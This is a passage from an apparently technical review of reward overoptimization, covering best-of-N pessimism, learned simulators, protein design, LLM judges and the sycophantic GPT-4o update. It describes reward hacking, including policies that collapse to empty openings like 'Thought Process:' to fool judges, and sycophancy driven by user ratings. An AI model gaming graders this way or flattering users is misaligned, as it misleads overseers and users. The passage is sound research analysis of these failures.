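| OASST, 1.4B | +4.2 | −12.1 | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +25.4 | +22.5 | +46.2 | +47.5 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +57.3 | +58.3 | +129.6 | +133.1 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +53.2 | +63.7 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N was worse than not selecting, and pessimism turned the loss into a small gain. With the strongest, pessimism reduced the gain on GSM8K by about 10 points, where the standard errors are about 2 points. On MATH, the standard errors are 7 to 12 points, so only the difference for OASST is clear. The comparison also favors pessimism, because β is tuned and N is not. When Huang and colleagues tuned N as well, the two methods performed about equally.

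Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, in which an answer is either right or wrong. If 20 percent of the reference policy's answers are right, a new policy can give only right answers by making each of them 5 times as likely. Its coverage coefficient and its largest ratio of new to old probability are then both 5. When these two numbers are equal, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower limit. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grading, such as grading the proof as well as the final answer, but leave this to future work.

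They also plotted the scores of all responses to one GSM8K question. With ArmoRM, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring right one, so best-of-N would always choose correctly with a large enough N. They acknowledge that their algorithm may be too conservative in such cases.

### Average reward and win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the claim that best-of-N is suboptimal, which an earlier paper co-written by Block had made. They note that well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the chi-squared version in the earlier paper's experiments, either by giving better answers or by needing fewer samples.

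Sriraman and Block mainly object to measuring success by average true reward, since people usually evaluate chatbots by comparing responses. They instead use the win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats one from the reference policy, and measure the proxy's error by how often it misorders two of the reference policy's responses. By these standards, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared version can be worse by any factor.

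The two results are compatible because a win rate ignores how much better one response is than another. The earlier lower bounds rely on rare responses with a very high true reward, but a response that is far better than the rest wins no more comparisons than one that is slightly better. Likewise, a disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as an answer that is slightly worse than the alternative. Win rate may therefore be suitable for choosing between two summaries, but it is a poor measure where a few answers could cause serious harm.

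Best-of-N can still fail by this measure when N is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the draws. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 responses in the running example and picks at random from the 100 with the highest scores. The draws contain the bad response once on average, so the developer returns it about 1 percent of the time, as with N = 100. Drawing more responses while keeping the fraction fixed does not raise this figure. The rule is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism, but the developer still has to choose the fraction.

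Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism on similar tasks, for N up to 1,024. Best-of-N eventually lost accuracy as the proxy score rose. InferenceTimePessimism avoided this decline but stopped improving early, even where the proxy was reliable enough for further gains.

Their alternative varies the weighting from prompt to prompt. If many responses score close to the maximum, it uses weights similar to the chi-squared ones. If high scores are rare, it moves toward the steeper weights of a KL penalty. This method reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism without the later decline. But like the chi-squared penalty, it uses only the proxy scores, so the distribution of those scores can help only as far as it happens to correlate with the proxy's errors.

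### A penalty on unfamiliar features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the reward model's internal features as well as its score. Their method reverses a technique from online reinforcement learning, which gives an agent a bonus for reaching states that a small network predicts badly. A large prediction error suggests that the state is new and worth exploring. With a fixed reward model, a new kind of response is a risk, so Yu and colleagues subtract the prediction error from the score as a penalty they call caution.

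The target of the prediction is the hidden state after the first ten layers of the reward model. A second, simpler network, the predictor, learns to reproduce this hidden state on responses that the policy wrote to GSM8K training problems. No one has to label the responses. The pessimistic score of a candidate y is

r(y) − λ · ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²,

where T(y) is the reward model's hidden state and P(y) is the prediction. Both the score and the penalty are first rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

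In the experiments, λ is a mixing weight rather than the multiplier in the formula. It runs from 0, which uses only the reward model, to 1, which uses only the penalty. If λ is 0.8, a candidate with a reward of 3 and a penalty of 4 scores 0.2 · 3 − 0.8 · 4 = −2.6. A candidate with a reward of 2 and an average penalty of 0 scores 0.4 and wins.

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was a small one from the OpenAssistant project. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Peak" is the highest accuracy at any N from 1 to 512, and "final" is the accuracy at N = 512.

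| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, final | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, final | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the combined score ended 9.6 points above accuracy with the reward model alone. Yu and colleagues describe the combined score's accuracy as rising steadily with N, but their figures show it falling 1.5 points from its peak. Their reported improvement of 15.5 percent over the reward model's final accuracy compares the combined score's peak with the reward model's lowest point.

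Final accuracy on GSM8K rose with λ, from 72.5 percent at λ = 0.2 to 76.0 at 0.4, 80.2 at 0.6 and 81.0 at 0.8. The paper's appendix gives the setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 is consistent with the main result. At that setting, the penalty counts four times as much as the reward model's score.

Predictors with the reward model's own architecture copied its features with about half the error of simpler ones, but their final accuracy was lower, at 78.4 to 80.2 percent compared with 81.3 to 82.2 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that an accurate predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar responses, which removes the signal. When they replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, final accuracy never exceeded 74.9 percent, so the penalty depends on features that the reward model has learned.

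### Corrected scores and typical answers

The predictor was trained only on GSM8K responses, so the other two datasets test whether the penalty transfers. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers mostly other kinds of reasoning. The penalty helped on both, but it helped most when used without the reward model's score. On BigBench-Hard, adding that score to the penalty reduced the final accuracy from 22.1 to 11.0 percent.

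If the penalty worked by correcting the reward model, combining the two should do better than using either alone. This happened only on GSM8K, where adding the reward model gained 0.8 points over the penalty alone at N = 512. Yu and colleagues attribute the other results to the difficulty of the problems. They think the reward model's judgments on those problems rest mainly on spurious patterns, which the penalty avoids by favoring familiar kinds of response.

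Under that explanation, much of the gain comes from choosing typical answers. Similarly, the Hopper agents learned to hop from meaningless rewards because staying close to the data was useful in itself. Selecting by the penalty alone is a control like those meaningless rewards, and it shows that on these tasks the method needs little or no information about which answers are better.

Typical answers may do well partly because of their format. The GSM8K prompt tells the model to put its final number after four hash signs. In one of the paper's examples, a borrower owes $100 at 2 percent interest a month and repays after three months. One response treats the rate as annual, gives $105 and omits the hash signs. It has a high reward and a large penalty. Another gives the correct $106 in the required format, and has a low reward and a small penalty. It is unclear from this example whether the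 wrong reasoning or the missing hash signs made the first response's penalty larger.

Yu and colleagues say that most responses to easy problems contain the right answer but some don't follow the format, and that the penalty filters those out. The reward model's 1.7 percent on BigBench-Hard also suggests that formatting is a factor, because many questions in that benchmark offer only a few options and random guessing should score much higher. Two further controls would help to separate the explanations: best-of-N restricted to correctly formatted responses, and a majority vote among the final answers, which selects typical answers without a reward model.

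Even if format explains most of the gain, the penalty prevented a real failure. A reward model that prefers long, badly formatted answers is making an error, and a larger N makes such answers more likely to be selected. But a developer could fix that error with a format check, so the experiment is weak evidence that the penalty would catch errors that are harder to describe.

### Penalties on the distribution and on single responses

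Yu and colleagues criticize InferenceTimePessimism for penalizing all unfamiliar responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. In their view, this blocks good responses that are only slightly unusual. Huang and colleagues' weights do depend only on the proxy score. If two candidates both score 0.9, they get the same weight even if one is an ordinary solution and the other is gibberish, whereas the caution penalty can score them differently.

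The chi-squared method has a stronger guarantee because its bound holds for any proxy with a given mean squared error, whichever scores are wrong. The caution penalty has to be large where the proxy is wrong, and Yu and colleagues prove this condition only for a simplified linear model. In that model, the true reward depends on certain features, and the proxy scores those features correctly but also rewards irrelevant ones. The predictor learns from data without the irrelevant features, so its error on a response measures how strongly the response displays them.

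Two assumptions limit what this proof explains. In the experiments, the predictor learns from the policy's own samples, which would contain the irrelevant features too. The model also uses normal distributions, under which the true reward from best-of-N never declines as N grows. If the irrelevant features affect the proxy score as much as the true reward does, the gain from best-of-N keeps rising and stays at about 71 percent of the best possible gain at every N. The theorem therefore shows how a penalty could improve selection, but not how it could prevent the decline that the experiments are meant to prevent.

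The methods differ most clearly on in-support error. In the variant of the running example where 1,000 of the 10,000 responses flatter the user and score 1, a predictor trained on the policy's samples has seen many flattering responses. It should therefore predict their features well and add almost no penalty. Selecting by the combined score then works like ordinary best-of-N, which returns a flattering response about 99 percent of the time with 44 draws. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.1 does not detect the error either, but it limits flattery to the 55 percent calculated earlier for the chi-squared policy.

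Yu and colleagues compared their penalty with chi-squared sampling on GSM8K and found the penalty more robust. Combining the two gave about the same stability as the penalty alone. The comparison covered only one policy and one task, and the predictor was trained on that same task.

Both papers use policies of at most 7 billion parameters, and their most striking results come from weak reward models, but the failure also occurs with stronger ones. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes best-of-N with an 8-billion-parameter policy and a newer reward model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-V2. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the proxy score kept rising while accuracy fell, with N at most 48.

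The problem also occurs when the candidates are robot actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that control robots from images and instructions. As N grew, selection increasingly favored actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic. Choosing randomly among the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely, helped only modestly. Favoring high scores too strongly still led to overestimated actions being chosen, while favoring them too weakly wasted useful information in the scores. No single setting was best on both of the study's measures for every type of error.

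## Learned simulators and learned design objectives

Critics and reward models score actions directly, whereas a learned simulator, also called a world model, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and often the reward. An agent can try out many plans in the simulator and choose the one with the highest simulated return. That return is also a proxy, and the agent can exploit its errors.

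### How planning finds a simulator's errors

Researchers train a simulator on the same kind of recorded transitions that offline Q-learning uses. The training target is the next state in the record, so training the simulator involves no bootstrapping. But the record provides little evidence about states and actions it doesn't contain. If the robot never walks into a wall in the recorded data, the simulator may predict that it would pass through one, and the shortest simulated route to a goal behind a wall then goes through the wall.

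Planning makes a simulator's rare errors common in the plans an agent chooses. Suppose that 0.1 percent of simulated transitions are wrong and lead to a large, undeserved reward. A random 50-step plan has about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one of them. If an agent compares 1,000 such plans, about 49 contain an error, and the agent picks one of those.

A simulated plan continues from states that the simulator has produced instead of recorded ones, so one wrong prediction can move the rest of the plan to states that the data don't cover. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use an exact formula for the total error of a policy's simulated return:

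simulated return − true return = γ · Σ n(s, a) · [V(predicted next state) − V(real next state)].

Here n(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s in the simulator, and V is the policy's true value from a state, averaged over possible outcomes. A wrong prediction is harmless if the predicted and real next states have the same value. But a policy can raise its simulated return by visiting the transitions that the simulator overrates, where the bracket is positive.

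### An uncertainty penalty and a stopping rule

MOPO, a method from 2020, trains the policy in the simulator on a penalized reward,

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u estimates the simulator's error. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, no policy's penalized return exceeds its true return. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99, the theory sets λ to 99, so an error of 0.01 already cancels a full point of reward. In practice, Yu, Thomas and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune. For u they train several simulators and take the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts for the outcome. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee.

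One test of MOPO used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The data came from a robot learning to run straight ahead, but the new reward was for running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO earned an average return of 2,530.9, compared with 13.6 for the method it builds on, which has no penalty. The best run in the data scored 2,311.9 under the new reward, and BEAR, which keeps the policy's actions within the support of the data, earned 1,658.2. MOPO's penalty allowed the robot to leave the data where the simulator seemed reliable. The unpenalized method can also succeed. In a similar task where HalfCheetah had to jump, it earned 2,971.4, well above the best recorded run's 1,808.6.

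*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It trains four simulators and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the agent moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it receives a very low reward forever.

Suppose that rewards range from −1 to 1, HALT gives a reward of −1 per step and the discount is 0.99. A policy that earns 0.5 at every step and stays in familiar states has a discounted return of 50. A policy that earns 1 for 100 steps and then enters HALT has a return of 63.4 − 36.6 = 26.8, so the agent chooses the first. Under MOPO, the agent could instead cross a small uncertain region, incur the penalty and return to familiar states.

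MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, while the next best method led in 5. Without the HALT rule, planning worked well at first, but on three of the four robots performance could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates. The true return rose and then fell, as the gold score did when policies maximized a reward model.

Pessimism cannot replace missing data here either. With the rewards above, unlimited data from the recorded policy, and a perfect planner, MOReL's shortfall is at most 200 · 0.99^T, where T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. This bound is 1.3 for T = 500 and 73 for T = 100. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method can do much better.

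*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots. Many newer simulators generate video, which makes their errors harder to judge by eye. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that a simulator can look convincing and still rank policies incorrectly. It says the most stringent test of a simulator's reliability is whether a policy optimized against it can exploit it.

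*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) comes close to such a test. It trained policies on two manipulation tasks in seven learned simulators, then evaluated them in the original simulator. All improved on the policy they started from but did worse than policies trained in the original simulator. The paper reports the best score each run reached within its training budget, so a later decline would not appear in the results.

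### Simulators that misrank policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the failure by how a simulator ranks policies. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

true return of π > true return of π′, but simulated return of π < simulated return of π′.

The definition follows one that Skalse and others proposed for reward hacking in 2022, in which a true reward and a proxy reward rank two policies in opposite orders.

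The paper proves that any such simulator error has an equivalent reward error. The equivalent proxy keeps the real environment and sets the reward for each state and action to the discounted number of times π′ visits it minus the number for π. This proxy ranks π′ above π, although π has the higher true return. Some reward errors, however, have no equivalent simulator error. For example, if an agent earns a point whenever it presses the left button, whatever the state, a proxy that rewards the right button instead reverses the ranking of "always left" and "always right". An error about the next state can't reverse that ranking, because the reward doesn't depend on the state. Constructing the equivalent reward also requires knowing which two policies the simulator misranks, so the method can only redescribe a known failure, not predict one.

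Exploitation is nearly unavoidable when the policy set is large. Suppose a small increase in the probability of action A in one state adds 1 point to both the real and the simulated return, while the same increase for action B in another state adds 1 real point but 1.1 simulated points. A new policy raises the probability of A by 1.05 times that amount and lowers the probability of B by the original amount. Its real return is 0.05 higher and its simulated return is 0.05 lower, so the simulator ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

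Preventing such reversals requires every small change that improves the real return to improve the simulated one too. The paper proves that if this holds for all policies in some small region, the simulator must either rank all policies exactly as reality does or give every policy the same return. Any other simulator therefore misranks some policies that are arbitrarily close to optimal, not only bad ones.

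The theorem does not show that the misranking is large or that training would find it. The theorem also does not depend on data coverage. The error-regret mismatch theorems rely on actions that are rare in the data, but a simulator can be exploitable because of small errors in common transitions, so exploitation in this sense is broader than extrapolation error.

To separate serious cases from trivial ones, the paper calls a simulator ε-exploitable if the true and simulated returns each favor a different policy by more than ε. Let δ be the simulator's largest error for any state and action, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference between the predicted and true probability of any set of next states). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulator is not ε-exploitable as long as

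1/(1 − γ) ≤ H, where H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

The left-hand side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. For a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, the safe horizon H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps.

A simple case shows that the limit is exact. An agent earns 1 point per step until it falls into a pit, and nothing after that. In reality, the left button is safe and the right button causes a fall 1 percent of the time, but the simulator has the buttons reversed. With a horizon of 11, always pressing left is worth 11 and always pressing right is worth 10. The simulator swaps these values, so its two estimates are each off by exactly 1 point, in opposite directions.

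With the same tolerance, a horizon of 101 steps requires an error of at most 0.0001. If the tolerance grows with the horizon and stays at one eleventh of the highest possible return, an error of 0.001 is enough. Offline simulators will rarely meet either condition, because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those missing from the data. If the simulator is completely wrong about a single transition, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is two steps. MOReL's guarantee avoids this problem by requiring accuracy only for states and actions that its detector treats as known.

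### Searching for new designs

Engineers often have a fixed set of past designs, such as proteins, materials or robot bodies, with a measured value for each. In offline model-based optimization, they train a network to predict the value of a design, then search for new designs with high predictions. The search can find designs that the predictor overrates, even though each design is a single choice, with no later states or bootstrapping, and the labels are measurements rather than human feedback.

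*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) shows this with gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a design to raise its predicted value. In one task, gradient ascent proposed 128 body designs for Ant. The best had a true score of 0.293, compared with 0.565 for the best design in the data.

Their remedy trains the predictor f to give lower values to its own optimizer's outputs. At each training step:

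1. Take a recorded design and apply 50 steps of gradient ascent to it, using the current predictor.
2. Lower the prediction for the resulting design, and raise the prediction for the recorded one.
3. Fit the recorded design's measured value as usual.

The loss is

½ · mean of (f(x) − y)² + α · [mean f of the optimizer's outputs − mean f of recorded designs],

where x is a recorded design and y is its measured value. This is the loss of conservative Q-learning with designs in place of actions and measurements in place of bootstrapped targets. The training procedure adjusts α so that, on average, the optimizer's outputs score at most a fixed amount above the recorded designs. The final search starts from the best recorded design and also takes 50 steps, so it should end among the kinds of design whose predictions training has lowered.

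Trabucco and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α and under strong assumptions about the network, the average prediction for these outputs is no higher than their average true value. The prediction for a single design can still be too high.

On seven tasks, the conservative predictor had a normalized average score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent and 0.852 for gradient ascent on the mean of an ensemble. It was the only method that improved on the best recorded design in every task. It had no advantage in designing eight-letter DNA sequences, where it scored 0.945 and plain gradient ascent scored 0.977. Only 65,536 such sequences exist, so an optimizer can't move very far from the data.

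Some of these scores come from another learned model. In the task of designing a bright green fluorescent protein (GFP), a network trained on more data supplies the "true" brightness. Eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865 on this task, so it hardly distinguishes them. *Overconfident Oracles* (2025) discusses the limits of such computational benchmarks, but *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) still evaluates designs with a network trained on a hidden, larger dataset. It also includes conservative objective models among its standard baselines.

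### Designs tested in the laboratory

Takizawa, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design*, made and tested their designs. They wanted an antibody that binds more strongly to MarvelD3, a protein found where cells join. Their predictor was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each sequence. The standard deviation grows as a sequence becomes less like the training data. One search maximized μ alone, and the other maximized

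0.15 · μ − σ.

With this weight, a sequence with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.2. It ranks below a sequence with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which scores 0.05.

The researchers tested the 48 highest-ranked sequences from each search. Cells produced almost all the antibodies from the penalized search, and five of them gave a stronger binding signal than any antibody in the training data. The sequences from the unpenalized search had higher predicted binding, but cells produced so little of these antibodies that the researchers could not measure their binding.

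This is strong evidence that the unpenalized search failed, but missing data are only part of the explanation. The predictor estimated binding, not whether cells could produce the antibody. An antibody must be produced before its binding can be measured, so the training data probably contained few or no antibodies that cells couldn't produce. Staying close to the data therefore helped for a reason separate from the predictor's accuracy. A third search that minimized σ alone would help separate the two effects. The five improvements are less certain than the difference in production, because the researchers measured each new antibody only once, and repeated measurements of a control antibody varied by about 16 percent.

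A learned model estimated the brightness of the 128 best sequences from each of the same two GFP searches. Its estimates did not differ significantly between the groups, which is why the laboratory test mattered.

In *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering*, Gelman, Johnson and colleagues (2025) varied how far the designs went beyond the data. They first trained a network on physics simulations of about 20 million GFP variants, then on the measured brightness of only 64. They then searched for variants with high predicted brightness that differed from natural GFP in five or ten places. The table shows how many of the resulting proteins were at least 10 percent as bright as natural GFP.

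| Substitutions used | Five changes | Ten changes |
|---|---|---|
| Only ones in the 64 measured variants | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Only ones absent from them | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Only one of 20 random variants with the same restrictions glowed, so the predictor was useful even for substitutions missing from its experimental training data. The simulations had covered these substitutions, which probably limited the extrapolation error. The groups are too small to estimate how quickly reliability falls.

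The first row is a support constraint on individual substitutions, much like BSPO's rule for individual tokens. The measured variants had 3.9 changes on average, so the designs with ten changes were new combinations of substitutions already in the data. They worked, probably because the effects of substitutions on proteins mostly add up, as Gelman and colleagues infer from the good performance of simple linear models. The effects of twenty compliments in an answer don't add up in this way, because the value of each compliment depends on how many others there are.

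An uncertainty estimate becomes less reliable if the search optimizes it directly. Protein designers often use pLDDT, a structure predictor's confidence in its own prediction, as a measure of quality. *RosettaSearch* (2026) describes a language model that raised this score by repeating short motifs and adding long runs of the amino acid alanine. Written feedback that ruled out such tricks constrained later proposals.

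A second predictor can catch some of the first one's errors. In *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026), a search for small antibodies used 53 percent of its budget on one of six starting structures because one predictor favored it. None of the resulting designs passed a second predictor's test. Ranking designs by the second predictor between rounds reduced the problem, although the two predictors could still share errors.

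*Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* reports laboratory measurements on a much larger scale, from a competition in which 28 teams designed proteins to help engineered immune cells recognize their targets. The organizers could test all but 204 of the 12,000 designs, and 42 percent dropped out during the cell-growth screen. The teams used many different methods, so the dropout rate does not measure how often designs exploited a predictor.

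Testing designs before use makes many errors tolerable. If each design independently has a 10 percent chance of working, testing 48 of them finds at least one success 99.4 percent of the time, and the failures waste only laboratory work. A chatbot that gave bad answers 90 percent of the time would be useless, because people usually see its answers before anyone has checked them. But testing can only select from what the search proposes. In the antibody experiment, all 48 unpenalized designs had the same problem, so testing more of them would probably not have helped. Pessimism was useful there because it produced designs that the laboratory could measure.

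## Pretrained judges, sycophancy and test gaming

The critics, reward models and predictors described so far learned from limited datasets, so researchers could usually name the inputs that the data lacked. This is harder for some graders that developers now use. A language model that grades answers has learned from an enormous range of text, ratings from ChatGPT's users are plentiful, and a program that runs tests has not learned from data at all. Policies exploit all three, but extrapolation error is not always the cause.

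### Judges that accept empty answers

Many questions in mathematics and science have one correct answer that can be written in several ways. Developers therefore give a language model, called a judge, the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and ask whether the response matches the reference. The policy receives a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The judge should be hard to fool, since the correct answer is in its prompt.

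*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed, with a policy of 7 billion parameters and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, of 72 billion. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. When the final policy was given 5,000 new questions, its whole response was "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of cases, and nearly all the other responses were similar openings with no solution. The judge accepted about 90 percent of these responses as correct.

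They then tested ten such responses on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Solution" in several languages. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error. The table gives the percentage of responses each judge accepted, first on average and then for the worst combination of response and question set.

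| Judge | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But broad pretraining had not removed their errors on odd inputs, and ordinary validation did not reveal them. On 500 genuine attempts at an answer, Cohen's kappa for agreement with human graders was 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

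Up to this point, the case looks like extrapolation error. The policy moved to responses that are rare among ordinary answers, and the proxy was wrong about them. The run did include a KL penalty, but its strength was only 0.01. Suppose the starting policy gives the bare response "Thought Process:" once in a million times. Always giving it then costs 13.8 nats, or 0.14 points of reward, while the judge's error is worth almost a full point. (This ignores the rescaling of rewards in the actual run.)

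Missing data may not be the whole explanation. Within the Qwen2.5 family, judges did not improve steadily with size. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, accepted few empty answers but hardly agreed with human graders. Acceptance of empty answers rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, was low at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response.

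To test this idea, they removed the question from the prompt. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on harder mathematics. It fell from 51.4 to 4.9 percent on one of the two sets of general reasoning questions, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on the other. The responses were just as strange without the question, so their strangeness alone cannot explain the error on most of the question sets. The judge usually rejects ordinary wrong answers, so it presumably falls back on its own solution mainly when the response contains no answer.

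Majority voting over five step-by-step judgments was not a reliable defense. It lowered the large judge's overall average from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised its rate on school arithmetic to 95.5 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the overall average rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. The prompt changed when voting was added, so these figures do not separate the two effects. Voting can only remove errors that vary between samples, just as an ensemble cannot remove errors its members share.

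### Adding the exploits as negatives

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge with new training examples. They took 20,000 questions from an existing dataset of 160,000 judged responses, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. This sentence typically restates the task, for example that one must find two sets and their intersection. They labeled all 20,000 sentences as wrong answers, added them to the dataset and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the result.

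The new judge accepted 0.1 percent of the empty answers on average and 2.9 percent in the worst case, although its training data contained none of the ten test responses. It agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

The added examples account for only part of this improvement. The same base model trained on the original 160,000 examples alone had an average of 1.1 percent and a worst case of 11.5 percent. Training on the original examples therefore removed most of the errors, and the added negative examples removed most of the rest. The labels in the original dataset came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepts two thirds of empty answers. The smaller judge probably avoided this fault because it learned from the larger judge's verdicts on real attempts, and those verdicts are mostly right.

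The repair resembles conservative Q-learning, which lowers the critic's values for unseen actions. But conservative Q-learning does so without evidence that the values are too high, so it can also penalize good actions. The repair's negative examples are openings without a solution, which are wrong answers, so their labels are correct. This makes the repair closer to collecting the missing data than to pessimism. Conservative Q-learning also keeps searching for actions that the current critic overrates, whereas the negative examples cover one family of exploits that the researchers already knew.

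New exploits of this kind are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short sentences for ones similar in meaning to the known exploits. One was "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted as a correct answer to half of the school arithmetic questions. They ran this search against GPT-4o, not the repaired judge. They leave open whether phrases from later in a solution, such as those that introduce a check of the result, can fool a judge in the same way.

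### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tended to endorse whatever the user believed or felt. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* reproduces an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

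OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and the weight of each signal shapes the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

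Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two new components each score the flattering answer 0.2 points higher. Adding either component alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.1, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

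The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because its measures of success included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal used to train the update. If users reward flattery, flattery looks like an improvement in the trial, and a larger trial would only measure that apparent improvement more precisely.

In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Even when an immediate rating accurately records what pleased someone, it can be a poor measure of what helped them. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

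The evidence about the cause is limited. OpenAI describes the ratings as one likely contributor among several and reports no training run that left out only the ratings.

### Ratings that reward agreement

Other evidence supports the claim that people reward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing human comparisons, in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

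In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the consequences of such a preference. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them as well as possible, so missing data play no part. For prompts that express a false belief, they divide responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Under weak optimization, agreement becomes more common if the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average score than correcting ones.

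Whether the reward model scores agreement above correction on average depends on the average log-odds with which annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, assuming that the Bradley-Terry model describes their choices. This average can be negative even when annotators favor agreement in most pairs. If they prefer the agreeing response 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are (9 · 0.405 − 4.595)/10, or about −0.09, and the reward model scores correction higher on average.

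Optimization can turn a small reward advantage into a large change in behavior. Suppose 30 percent of the reference policy's responses agree with a false belief, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.2 points above every correcting one. Optimizing with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises the share of agreeing responses from 30 to 76 percent. The new policy's coverage coefficient is only about 2.

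This is in-support error, like the error on the flattering responses in the running example, so remedies for missing data, such as support constraints and ensembles, do not address it.

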